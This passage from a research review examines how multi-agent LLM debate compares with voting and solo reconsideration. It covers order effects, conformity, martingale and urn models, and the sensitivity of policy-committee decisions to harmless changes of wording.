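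A prompt with 80 worked solutions is very different from a three-way discussion, and a test of GPT-4o, discussed in the next section, found only a small effect of peer order. But the two findings would be compatible even if display order had a strong effect in every setting. In a synchronous debate, all the solutions are written before any are read, so reordering them changes only where they appear in the prompt. In a round-robin debate, as Xu and colleagues point out, changing the speaking order also changes what later speakers write.

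Suppose that every model copies the last verdict in its prompt, which is the most extreme version of Zhang and colleagues' effect. Model A opens a round-robin debate by blaming Mara. B's prompt contains only A's verdict, so B blames her too, and C then copies B. The group always adopts the first speaker's verdict, even though each model copies only the most recent answer.

In an ordinary round-robin debate, the prompt lists the answers in the order the agents gave them, so the effect of speaking order is mixed with the effect of the answers' order in the prompt. To separate them, the program could keep the speaking order fixed and shuffle the earlier answers before each agent reads them.

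### Why one effect faded and the other lasted

Assigned roles are one possible reason. In Bandaru and colleagues' debates, the Republican and the Democrat each had a side to argue regardless of who spoke first, so every agent had heard both sides by the end of the first round. An exam team can settle on one answer in the first round, leaving no one to argue for another. The agreeableness experiment partly supports this explanation, since an agent that resisted the others kept its answer under discussion. However, neither experiment compared the same debate with and without assigned sides. The roles in the political debates were also fairly loose, since the Republican agents drifted towards the Democrats' position.

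Another experiment counts against this explanation. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) mainly studied how abusive language affects a debate. They assigned one agent to support a proposition and another to oppose it, told each to convince the other, and let the debate run until it reached a conclusion. The agent that argued first won significantly more than half the time with all three models they tested.

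| Model | Win rate of supporter when it opens | Win rate of opponent when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 58% | 62% |

If every debate had a winner, the supporter in the Llama debates won 69% of the time when it opened and 32% when it replied. Assigning sides therefore doesn't prevent speaking order from having an effect that lasts to the end of the debate. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes, anchoring on the first argument and a tendency to agree caused by training on human feedback, but they didn't test either.

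The choice of measure may explain more, because a small shift in attitude can change a vote. If the decisive member of a committee moves from 3.9 to 4.1 on Bandaru and colleagues' scale, the average attitude barely changes, but the committee's decision could flip. Xu and colleagues' influence measure also makes the effect stand out by excluding every question on which the models agreed from the start.

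In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents negotiate meeting times, the first speaker often anchored the negotiation by proposing times or ruling them out. Across all models, this showed up mainly in privacy, not in the quality of the schedule. First speakers scored 4.71 on a measure of excess privacy loss, and later speakers scored 3.78. Someone who looked only at the schedules could have concluded that speaking order hardly mattered.

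It is also possible that the political debates tended towards the same final attitudes from any starting point. The Republican agents moved towards the Democrats in debates with several different models, and Bandaru and colleagues attribute this to a leaning in the models. If that leaning prevails over ten rounds, the final attitudes would show a systematic shift and little path dependence, because the speaking order would affect only the attitudes along the way.

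The closing statement may have helped. For each agent, Bandaru and colleagues calculated

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{mean}}-A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{mean}}-A_{\text{first}}},$$

where $A_{\text{first}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the scores of its first and last statements and $A_{\text{mean}}$ is its average in between. A value of 1 means that the agent returned completely to its opening attitude, and a negative value means that it ended up further away. Asking for a closing statement, instead of an ordinary last turn, changed the Republican's average from −0.03 to −2.18. An agent that opened at 6 and averaged 5 in the middle rounds would end at about 2.8 with that ratio. The neutral agent's average rose from 0.31 to 0.43, so it returned somewhat further towards its opening attitude.

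The prompt for a closing statement seems to have brought out the model's own leaning in the Republican agent, which could make debates with different speaking orders end alike. The neutral agent's movement would make them end differently, because the order had already affected its opening statement. Bandaru and colleagues didn't compare the ratios across orders, so this part of the explanation remains a guess.

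The extra rounds alone are less likely to be the reason, because in a pilot test on 50 questions, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had mostly levelled off by the fourth round in either order. The choice of measure and the model's own leaning seem more convincing explanations than assigned roles. Taking a vote at the end of the political debates, in all six orders, would be an easy way to find out how much the measure matters.

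### Without an answer key

Researchers can use the influence measure unchanged on moral verdicts because it requires only each model's solo answer and the group's final one, not a correct answer. The Reddit debates were closer to the exam debates than to the political ones, since the models had no side to defend and could adopt another's verdict. That makes a lasting order effect more likely. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold also included moral questions, such as whether to legalise assisted suicide and whether the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was justified, but don't report the first speaker's advantage separately for each topic.

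The remedies carry over less well to moral questions. On exam questions there is a good reason to let the stronger model speak first or to make it less agreeable, because it is right more often. If three models disagree about Mara, telling one of them to stand firm only gives that model more say. Zhang and colleagues do without an answer key by putting the solution that most agents agree with at the end of the list. In their tests this usually raised accuracy by a few points at most. On a moral question it would only give the majority more influence than its numbers already do.

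Someone who uses a team of models to answer exam questions may not care that the speaking order changes one answer in eleven if the total score moves by only two points. Moral discussions don't offer that reassurance, because each changed blame verdict, as in the Reddit debates, affects a different person.

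## Debate compared with voting and with reconsidering alone

The exam teams in the last section discussed each question and then voted, so their scores mix several effects. A team can beat its members because they learned from one another, because voting cancels some random errors, or because each model had a second try. Separating these effects requires comparing the teams with the independent baseline and with models that each reconsider their answer without seeing anyone else's.

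Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made the first comparison and proposed a mathematical model to explain what they found.

### Beliefs as counts

In their model, an agent's belief is a list of numbers, one for each possible answer, that work like counts of evidence. Suppose five copies of a model judge Mara, and each starts with 6 counts for "nobody" and 4 for "Mara". To answer, a copy draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution that averages 0.6 for "nobody" and 0.4 for "Mara", then uses them to draw an answer. Averaged over the possible probabilities, the chance of "nobody" is 6/10.

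After each round, every copy adds one count for each answer it has read, including its own. If three copies answered "nobody" and two answered "Mara", the counts become 9 and 6, and the belief in "nobody" stays at 60%. If only one copy answered "nobody", they become 7 and 8, and the belief falls to 47%. The next round starts from the new counts.

Write $p$ for the belief in some answer, $S$ for the total of the counts and $N$ for the number of answers that each copy reads. If all the copies hold the belief $p$, then on average $Np$ of the new answers support it, so the expected belief after the update is

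$$\frac{Sp+Np}{S+N}=p.$$

This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. The belief can move a long way in one debate, but averaged over many debates it stays where it started. Choi and colleagues state the theorem for belief in the correct answer, but the proof doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so the theorem applies to every answer, including moral verdicts.

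The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a chain may not. Suppose the two agents at the ends read only the middle one, and each of the three starts with one count out of two for the correct answer. If only the first agent then answers correctly, the beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, and the middle agent's belief no longer matches the average. When the agents differ from the start, each one's belief can drift towards the others', but the pooled belief stays constant if everyone reads everyone and every agent's counts have the same total.

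The model's biggest simplification is that its agents count answers and ignore arguments. The agents also all answer at the same time, and Choi and colleagues leave round-robin debate to future work.

If five copies each have a 60% chance of answering "nobody" and vote immediately, a majority will choose it 68.3% of the time. In this model, exchanging answers once before voting lowers that slightly, to 67.5%. Each copy's average belief stays the same, but all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to depart from the usual verdict together.

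### Voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two small models on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two common-sense benchmarks, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two replies. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
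| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% by voting and between 67% and 76% after debate. On medicine, debate scored about one point higher than voting. Qwen's averages after three and five rounds of debate are lower than its average for a single answer, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single answer. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the tasks, voting and debate differed by at most about 1.5 points.

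These results seem to contradict Du and colleagues, who found in 2023 that debate did better than voting on school mathematics. Part of the reason may be the software that extracts the final answer from a model's reply. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier study's software with Qwen, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the models to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

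The evidence for the martingale is mixed. In one direct test, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same state. Qwen's accuracy changed little, from 36.3%, 40.0% and 37.1% to averages of 38.6%, 41.0% and 37.9%. On most tasks, the agents' average accuracy also stayed nearly flat from round 1 to round 5, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

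But those trajectories begin at round 1, when Qwen's average accuracy on arithmetic was 54%, compared with 81% for a single answer. If round 1 follows the first exchange, as it does in the paper's notation, the exchange itself lowered accuracy by 27 points. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found a similar pattern among models that evaluate other models' answers. The first round of debate significantly lowered the consistency of their judgments for every type of bias tested, and consistency recovered little in later rounds.

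The benchmark closest to a moral question, in which models choose between two replies, provides little evidence for or against debate. The two small models scored between 44% and 54% on it, close to chance, whether or not they debated.

### An urn with a steady average

A process can be strongly path-dependent even if its average stays constant. Choi and colleagues note that their model is closely related to Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. A small urn is enough to show why, though it is only an illustration and not a measurement of any language model.

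Put 6 white balls in an urn for "nobody" and 4 black ones for "Mara". The first speaker draws a ball at random, announces its verdict, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The next speaker does the same, and so on. The expected share of white balls is 60% at every step. In any single run, however, the share settles near some value that depends mostly on the early draws. Across runs, these final values follow a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, and the chance that one of them lies below one half is

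$$\sum_{k=6}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{9}=\frac{130}{512}\approx 25\%.$$

In a quarter of runs, the long-run majority goes against Mara, although every speaker started from an urn that favoured clearing her. The table compares this with separate votes that each have a 60% chance of clearing her.

| Chance that most verdicts blame Mara | 5 verdicts | 25 verdicts | 101 verdicts | No limit |
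|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 32% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Urn | 34% | 29% | 26% | 25% |

With five verdicts, debate and voting hardly differ. Beyond five, adding voters removes nearly all of the remaining randomness, while adding speakers to a debate removes little of it.

The long-run majority blames Mara in 17% of runs if the first draw is white and in 38% if it is black. Records of many runs wouldn't reveal that the first speaker was special, because the fiftieth speaker's verdict predicts the outcome just as well. But the fiftieth verdict is predictive only because it reflects the draws before it, so replacing it would change almost nothing, whereas replacing the first would have a much larger effect. A correlation between one speaker's verdict and the group's is therefore poor evidence of influence. To measure influence, a researcher has to change the speaking order or plant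 an answer.

The top row of the table illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as voters are added. Choi and colleagues prove a version in which the chance is at least $1-e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$ for $N$ voters who are each right with probability $p$. This bound is cautious, since for 25 voters at 60% it guarantees only 39%, while the true chance is 85%.

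Independence here means that, for a given question, knowing one vote doesn't help you predict the others. Separate calls to one model with the same prompt satisfy this, because the program samples each answer separately. The other condition fails on questions that the model usually gets wrong, where adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, and different models often share some, so a large panel is less reliable than its size suggests. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Kohli in which correlated errors left panels of model judges with far fewer effective votes than members.

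Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for this loss. If any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ of them are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Any two verdicts from the urn have a correlation of 1/11, so even an endless discussion is worth at most 11 separate votes. Eleven independent voters at 60% would blame Mara 25% of the time, the same as the urn in the long run.

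That figure depends on how many balls the urn holds at the start. With 60 white and 40 black balls, the long-run majority blames Mara in only about 2% of runs, because no early draw makes much difference. The average share is 60% in both urns, and the theorem applies to both. Flat average accuracy therefore can't show how much path dependence real debates have, and measuring it requires running the same debate repeatedly.

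### A second try without peers

A model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions separately. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again three times, always starting from the same first answer: once after reconsidering alone, once after reading only the other copies' answers, and once after reading those answers with the reasoning.

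| Condition | Answers changed, disputed questions | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | none | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Reading the others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Reading answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

In the solo condition, 37% of the answers changed with no peer present, so the changes in the last two rows can't all be attributed to peer influence. Among the answers that stayed the same in the solo condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the copy read only the others' answers.

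Even this lower figure may include changes that the peers did not cause. An answer that stays the same in one solo attempt might change in the next. On another set of questions, Hao and colleagues made three identical calls with the randomness setting at zero, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers still disagreed. Wording also mattered on those questions, where asking a copy to reconsider changed 16.7% of answers and neutrally asking it to answer again changed 8.8%.

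Reading the others' reasoning helped individual copies, but the majority was no more accurate than after solo reconsideration, and the debate used 57% more text. The majority was right only after full debate on 107 questions, and only after solo reconsideration on another 107. Some of these differences would probably have appeared between two runs of solo reconsideration too, so discussion may not have caused all of them.

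The peers' influence didn't reliably lead to correct answers. Of the 960 switches behind the 29.3%, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. The number of peers favouring an answer had a strong effect. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the urn model, each additional verdict has about the same effect, but here the second correct peer added 47 percentage points and the first only 8. GPT-4o therefore responds more to the balance of opinion than the urn model assumes. A group of such models would settle early on whichever answer happened to be ahead.

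GPT-4o isn't typical of all models. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

### Opinions that stay put

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that models kept their initial answers much more often. The study used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Two or three models each chose an answer and gave reasons, then replied to one another for four or five turns. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from two other developers. Depending on the group, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

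Qian's models and tasks both differ from those of Hao and colleagues. All of Qian's models are newer than GPT-4o and reason before they reply. Survey questions have no correct answer, so a model that gives a defensible opinion has less reason to change it than one that has made a physics error. The spread from 12% to 74% among models on a single exam suggests that the choice of model alone could explain much of the difference.

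Selection also matters, because Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the copies had disagreed, while Qian included debates whose members agreed from the start and had no reason to change their choice. In Qian's two-model debates, after a peer had pushed back, models changed their choice in roughly 22% of turns in the two GPT-5.6 line-ups and about 11% in the mixed one. The 22% figure isn't far from the 29.3% for GPT-4o.

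The instructions changed the models' messages far more than their choices. When told to be friendly, the models strongly agreed with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. In another test, Qian secretly told one member to oppose the other's conclusion. The other member then changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Open disagreement in a transcript is therefore no better evidence than agreement that the members reconsidered anything.

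If a model's first answer is partly a matter of chance, defending it through five turns of debate can preserve that arbitrariness rather than remedy it. The probability of the option Qwen3.8-27B went on to hold averaged 45.9% before it stated an answer and 93.0% once its answer was in the prompt. For Inkling the figures were 77.7% and 98.7%. Qian measured these probabilities with the models' reasoning switched off, so they don't show how often a full rerun would produce a different choice. They are consistent with GPT-4.1's inertia in the Reddit debates.

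If a group votes after debating and almost no models change sides, the final vote is nearly the same as a vote on the first answers. The debate has then neither added much path dependence nor removed much rerun variability.

### A correct answer that others can recognise

There are also theoretical reasons to expect more from debate. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains how this fits with the martingale result.

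Hu and colleagues assume that a hidden concept $\theta$, roughly a way of understanding the question, determines how likely each answer is. A model that reads the question $x$ and its peers' answers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ treats all of them as evidence about the right concept. The probability of its next answer $z$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_\theta P(z\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

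The crucial assumption is a "correct seed", meaning that at least one first answer fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. Such an answer raises the weight of the true concept for every model that reads it, and further rounds can strengthen the effect. The same answer would lose a vote if only one model had given it. According to Yoa and colleagues, the two theorems describe different situations. Debate neither helps nor hurts on average when the models are alike and only count answers, but it helps when one answer carries information that the other models can recognise.

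The product at the end of the formula is a weakness as well as a strength. Mara's case can be read as a broken promise or as a family emergency. If a verdict against her is twice as likely under the first reading, five such verdicts multiply the odds of that reading by $2^5$, or 32. But if four of the five only echo the first speaker, the odds should only double. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula and similarly concludes that debate can strengthen a correct hypothesis when the answers are diverse and entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

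A moral question may have no true concept for a seed to fit. The idea still partly applies, though, because one model may raise a point that the others missed but accept once they read it. In one of Qian's debates, for example, a member changed its choice after a peer pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests giving the members different information or tools so that they have more to tell one another.

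It is hard to tell from a point's persuasiveness whether it deserves its influence. Hao and colleagues chose exam questions on which GPT-4o seemed susceptible to error and gave three models wrong answers to them. Adding a plausible but false explanation increased how often the models adopted the wrong answer, from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. On a moral question, researchers could at least test whether a point changes the verdict regardless of which model raises it and at what stage, which would make the change a systematic shift.

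### Weighting answers by confidence

The average stays constant because every answer counts equally, so one way to change it is to give some answers more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), each agent states a confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer, and the others take it into account. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the correct answer then rises from round to round if more confident answers are more often correct.

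Models tend to be overconfident, so this condition doesn't hold automatically. Zhu and colleagues trained for it with a reward based on

$$z\log w+(1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $w$ is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping the five that covered the most distinct answers, which raises the chance that a correct one is among them.

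With both changes, debate beat the vote on every benchmark for two small models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Ordinary debate mostly did worse than the vote. The main results include one vote for each base model but none for the trained versions, so part of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the discussion. Using only the more varied starting answers lowered debate's accuracy below the vote's on the full MMLU exam for both models.

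Neither change transfers easily to moral questions. Without a correct verdict there is no $z$, and so nothing to reward. Selecting for variety also makes rare verdicts more likely to enter the debate. If a model blames Mara in 10% of its answers, a random group of five contains such an answer 41% of the time, but a pool of ten contains one 65% of the time, and the selection rule would always select it. On an exam question, the other debaters may recognise the rare answer as correct. In Mara's case, it might add a neglected argument, or it might only push the debate towards blaming her.

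Researchers could still measure confidence without an answer key, for example by how often a model repeats its verdict in separate runs. Weighting verdicts by this measure would make the result vary less between reruns, since models that waver would count for less. It would also give more weight to a model like GPT-4.1, whose separate verdicts are steady but not necessarily fair. Researchers would have to measure confidence before the debate, because stating an answer is enough to make a model look sure of it.

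### Training models to debate

The formula for effective votes comes from a paper about a third remedy. Liu and colleagues add a term to the count model for an agent's own assessment of what it has read, which they call private critique. The expected belief in the correct answer becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta}{S+C},$$

where $S$ is the total of the counts so far and $C$ is the weight that the new round adds. The quantity $\delta$ is the extra support that the critique gives to the correct answer, beyond what the agent's current belief would give it. If $\delta$ is zero, the martingale returns. Because $S$ grows with every round, a constant $\delta$ moves the belief less and less. Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason why debates often improve at first and then get worse.

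To increase $\delta$, they had a model solve mathematics problems several times. They then showed it two of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct one. When they paired the two most common answers, they shuffled the order so that the model wouldn't learn to pick an answer by its position, since the most common answer is usually right. They report better results in debates on mathematics benchmarks.

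The same term helps explain a moral result that the plain count model can't. If copies of one model only added up each other's ratings, discussion would not change their average rating. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, however, groups of copies became more willing to accept direct harm for a greater good. Something they read or wrote pushed them in one direction, which amounts to a $\delta$ favouring one kind of verdict. On a moral question, the sign of $\delta$ shows only which way the group will move, not whether the move is an improvement, as it would on a mathematics problem.

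Training could change that push, but someone would have to choose which verdicts to reward, and the debates would then tend towards that person's judgment. A more neutral option would be to reward a model for reaching the same verdict whichever of two arguments comes first. This targets path dependence directly and doesn't require anyone to specify the correct verdicts, but a model that blames Mara every time, whatever the arguments, would earn the full reward.

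## Policy committees given harmless changes of wording

Groups can end on opposite verdicts even when the average stays flat, as the urn example illustrates, so measuring this variation requires running the same discussion many times. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, did this with committees of five agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. Their 12 scenarios cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Nearly all offer three options, which the researchers tried to make about equally attractive. In one health scenario, the committee chooses between single-payer insurance, a public option alongside private plans, and regulated competition among insurers.

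In each round, an agent's prompt contains the scenario, a table of the committee's current state and the 15 most recent arguments (three rounds' worth). The agent writes a new argument and a line of numbers showing how strongly it prefers each option.

### Exact reruns and nearby wordings

Shimao and colleagues ran these committees in two ways. In the first, they ran Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on their own hardware and made it always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). They also fixed every other source of chance, so a rerun reproduces the whole discussion exactly. Then they changed only the text of the scenario. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten AI-written rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

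For the second, they sent identical prompts to commercial models about 20 times per condition, with the temperature at zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, but even at zero, more chance remains than many users expect. Hao and colleagues also found variation when they repeated identical calls to GPT-4o.

If wordings replace speaking orders in the first section's formula, the two set-ups isolate different terms. In the deterministic committees, rerunning a wording always gives the same result, so all the disagreement comes from the variance between wordings. In the commercial committees, the wording is fixed, so all the disagreement comes from differences between reruns.

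A deterministic procedure can still be arbitrary. If a court blamed Mara whenever the written complaint had an even number of letters, every rerun would give the same verdict, but correcting a typo could reverse it. Repeating one input can't show that a procedure is stable, because stability also requires that inputs with the same meaning lead to the same output.

### How far apart the discussions drift

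Write $\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(r)}$ for the average of the five agents' preferences in round $t$ of run $r$. With $R$ runs, the distance between them is the average over all pairs:

$$D(t)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(i)}-\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(j)}\right\rVert_2.$$

If one committee's average preferences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between them is 0.14. Two committees that fully support different options are 1.41 apart, the maximum.

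The growth rate $\hat\lambda$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of $D(t)$ from round 3 to round 20. Over those 17 steps, the fitted distance is multiplied by $e^{17\hat\lambda}$, which is about 1.5 for a rate of 0.022 and about 5 for a rate of 0.095.

A high rate doesn't imply that decisions changed. A distance can grow fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, while the committees still almost agree. The fit also leaves out whatever drove the runs apart in the first two rounds. In the paper's supplement, two conditions had rates of about 0.030, but in one every run ended on the same decision, while in the other a third of runs departed from the most common decision. Where Shimao and colleagues report how often decisions flipped, those figures are more informative than the rate.

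### Roles, mixed models and the chair

Some committees had roles. Four members argued from the standpoint of welfare, rights, equity or security, and a chair had the job of synthesis. The researchers also compared five copies of GPT-4.1-mini with mixed committees of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For the health-insurance scenario at temperature zero, the growth rates were:

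| Committee | Without roles | With roles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.0221 (distance × 1.5) | 0.0541 (× 2.5) |
| Mixed models | 0.0947 (× 5.0) | 0.0519 (× 2.4) |

Assigning roles increased drift in committees made up of copies of the same model. Mixing different models also increased drift, but committees with both roles and mixed models drifted much less than those with mixed models alone. Perhaps the roles gave the different models fixed positions that small changes in wording couldn't easily change.

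The effect of roles depends heavily on the question. In the supplement's figures for GPT-4.1-mini, roles raised the rate in six of the 12 scenarios and lowered it in the other six. Distance typically increased 1.9-fold with roles and 1.5-fold without. Roles raised the rate for all five tested models on one immigration scenario, which offered a humanitarian policy, a balanced points system and a policy of deterrence and verification. The researchers report flips in most detail for this scenario.

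| GPT-4.1-mini committee, immigration scenario | Growth in distance | Runs that departed from the most common decision | Median round in which a majority formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No roles | × 1.1 | 0% | 1 |
| All five roles | × 4.2 | 45% | 2 |
| Without the chair's role | × 1.7 | 0% | 16 |
| Without the welfare role | × 3.2 | 30% | 2 |
| Without the rights role | × 3.3 | 50% | 2 |
| Without the equity role | × 2.0 | 25% | 2 |
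| Without the security role | × 4.0 | 45% | 2 |

With all five roles, nine of 20 identical runs departed from the usual decision, so two runs picked at random would reach different decisions at least half the time. Lowering the temperature didn't make the decisions more consistent, as the share of departing runs stayed between 40% and 55% at eight settings between 0 and 0.7.

Removing the chair's instructions reduced the number of flips from nine to none, with 20 runs in each condition, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other member did so less than once. This is probably because the other members each had a concern to defend, while the chair had to combine what it read and so followed the balance of the latest arguments. When the others are split, such a member decides the outcome. Without the chair's role,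 the committee typically needed 16 rounds to form a majority but made the same decision every time, so in this case quick agreement did not indicate a reproducible decision.

The chair's role increased the growth rate in all five scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tested it, but the evidence is strong only for this scenario and the one on health insurance.

The immigration scenario also shows why the deterministic set-up was necessary. In another test, the researchers gave the GPT-4.1-mini committee six wordings of the scenario, and two led to a different decision from the other four. They attribute the difference to wording, but the decision flips in 45% of runs even when the prompts are identical, so two flips in six would not be surprising if wording had no effect.

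### Judging once or deliberating for 20 rounds

In the deterministic committees, any difference between runs must come from the wording. Shimao and colleagues define fragility as one minus the share of wordings that lead to the most common decision, so at a fragility of 0.60, only eight of the 20 wordings lead to that decision. Fragility was especially high for the health-insurance scenario, for one choice between a universal basic income, targeted payments and a negative income tax, and for one scenario each on climate and online speech. For health insurance, the discussions diverged both when only the phrasing varied and when only the formatting did. Rephrasing may shift the emphasis slightly, but a change of formatting gives no reason to prefer one insurance system over another.

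The researchers then had the same committees judge each wording once, with every member answering independently. The committees' decisions were often less sensitive to wording than after deliberation, particularly on health insurance, income and climate, though not in every setting. The researchers don't report in the text how many decisions flipped under each procedure, so the size of the difference is unclear.

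This experiment is the most direct test so far of whether discussion removes arbitrariness. It compares the same model on the same wordings, with no random variation between runs. On several questions, the independent members were somewhat sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording, and 20 rounds of discussion made the decision more sensitive.

The independent committees also lacked the usual advantage of voting, which is that individual errors average out. When a model always picks the most probable token, five copies with the same prompt give the same answer. In the committees without roles, the members' prompts were nearly the same, so the one-shot verdict was close to a single model's answer. Verdicts reached by deliberation were often even more sensitive to harmless changes of wording.

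A vote could do better if each member read a different wording. Suppose a fifth of all harmless wordings lead a model to the less common of two decisions. If five copies of the model each read a wording picked at random, a majority will choose that decision only about 6% of the time. Shimao and colleagues didn't test this method, but it addresses the influence of wording directly and requires no discussion.

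However, the deliberating committee produces 100 answers, compared with five from the one-shot committee. Part of the extra fragility may come from answering repeatedly, since GPT-4o also changed many of its exam answers when it reconsidered them alone. A fairer test would include a single model that rereads and revises its own arguments for 20 rounds.

The choice of model may also exaggerate the effect. The small Qwen2.5 was among the models that yielded most in Wang and Koch's experiments, so a committee of its copies is unusually likely to pass on an early difference. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested debate on a fact-extraction task, one round of debate made stronger models' accuracy slightly more consistent between runs. It raised the weaker Phi-3.5-Vision's average accuracy from 46.7% to 53.9%, but also raised the standard deviation between runs from 2.7 to 3.9 points. This is only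 indirect evidence about single decisions, because individual answers can change while total accuracy stays the same, but it suggests that a committee of stronger models might amplify small differences less.

On the immigration scenario, the runs of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 committees all drifted apart at temperature zero, with or without roles. That makes it harder to blame the drift on small models alone. But the researchers report no one-shot baseline for these commercial committees, so the results don't show whether the same models would have been steadier if they had voted without talking.

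### Where two discussions part

In a deterministic committee, two discussions stay identical until an agent writes a different token, which then enters the prompts of the agents that speak next. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied this step in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, using the health-insurance scenario and the same small model.

Before writing a token, a model scores every candidate. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and a small margin means the choice was close. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai stopped the model at selected tokens and shifted its internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the scores. They then let it continue and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

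The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at close choices (11.8%) and in none of the 2,560 trials at clear choices. More than half of the 604 changes came from the largest displacements, which were as large as the internal state. Displacements of at most a tenth of that size changed the text in about 4% of trials at close choices. Of the displacements that narrowed the margin, 43.3% changed the text, compared with 2.5% of those that widened it.

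The researchers followed 15 of the altered discussions through all 20 rounds. The text stayed different from the original in every one, but in 11 of them neither the agents' stated preferences nor the decision changed. Three ended in a different decision. In 16 unaltered control runs, the whole discussion repeated exactly.

The study shows that changing one token can change a committee's decision, though it doesn't always. These numbers don't show how often that would happen in a real committee, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai chose where to intervene and the displacements don't imitate anything that normally happens to a model.

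The paper also states that its results don't show that committees amplify a change more than a single model would. A model writing alone also reads its own earlier words, so one different token can redirect a long solo answer too. To separate this effect from the committee's, an experiment would have to continue the same altered text under three conditions, with a committee, with a single agent, and with agents who can't read one another.

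Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. If both cooperate, each gets three points, but if one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets five and the cooperator gets none. The researchers described the same strategic persona either plainly or in a more descriptive style and measured how much the change in wording affected cooperation.

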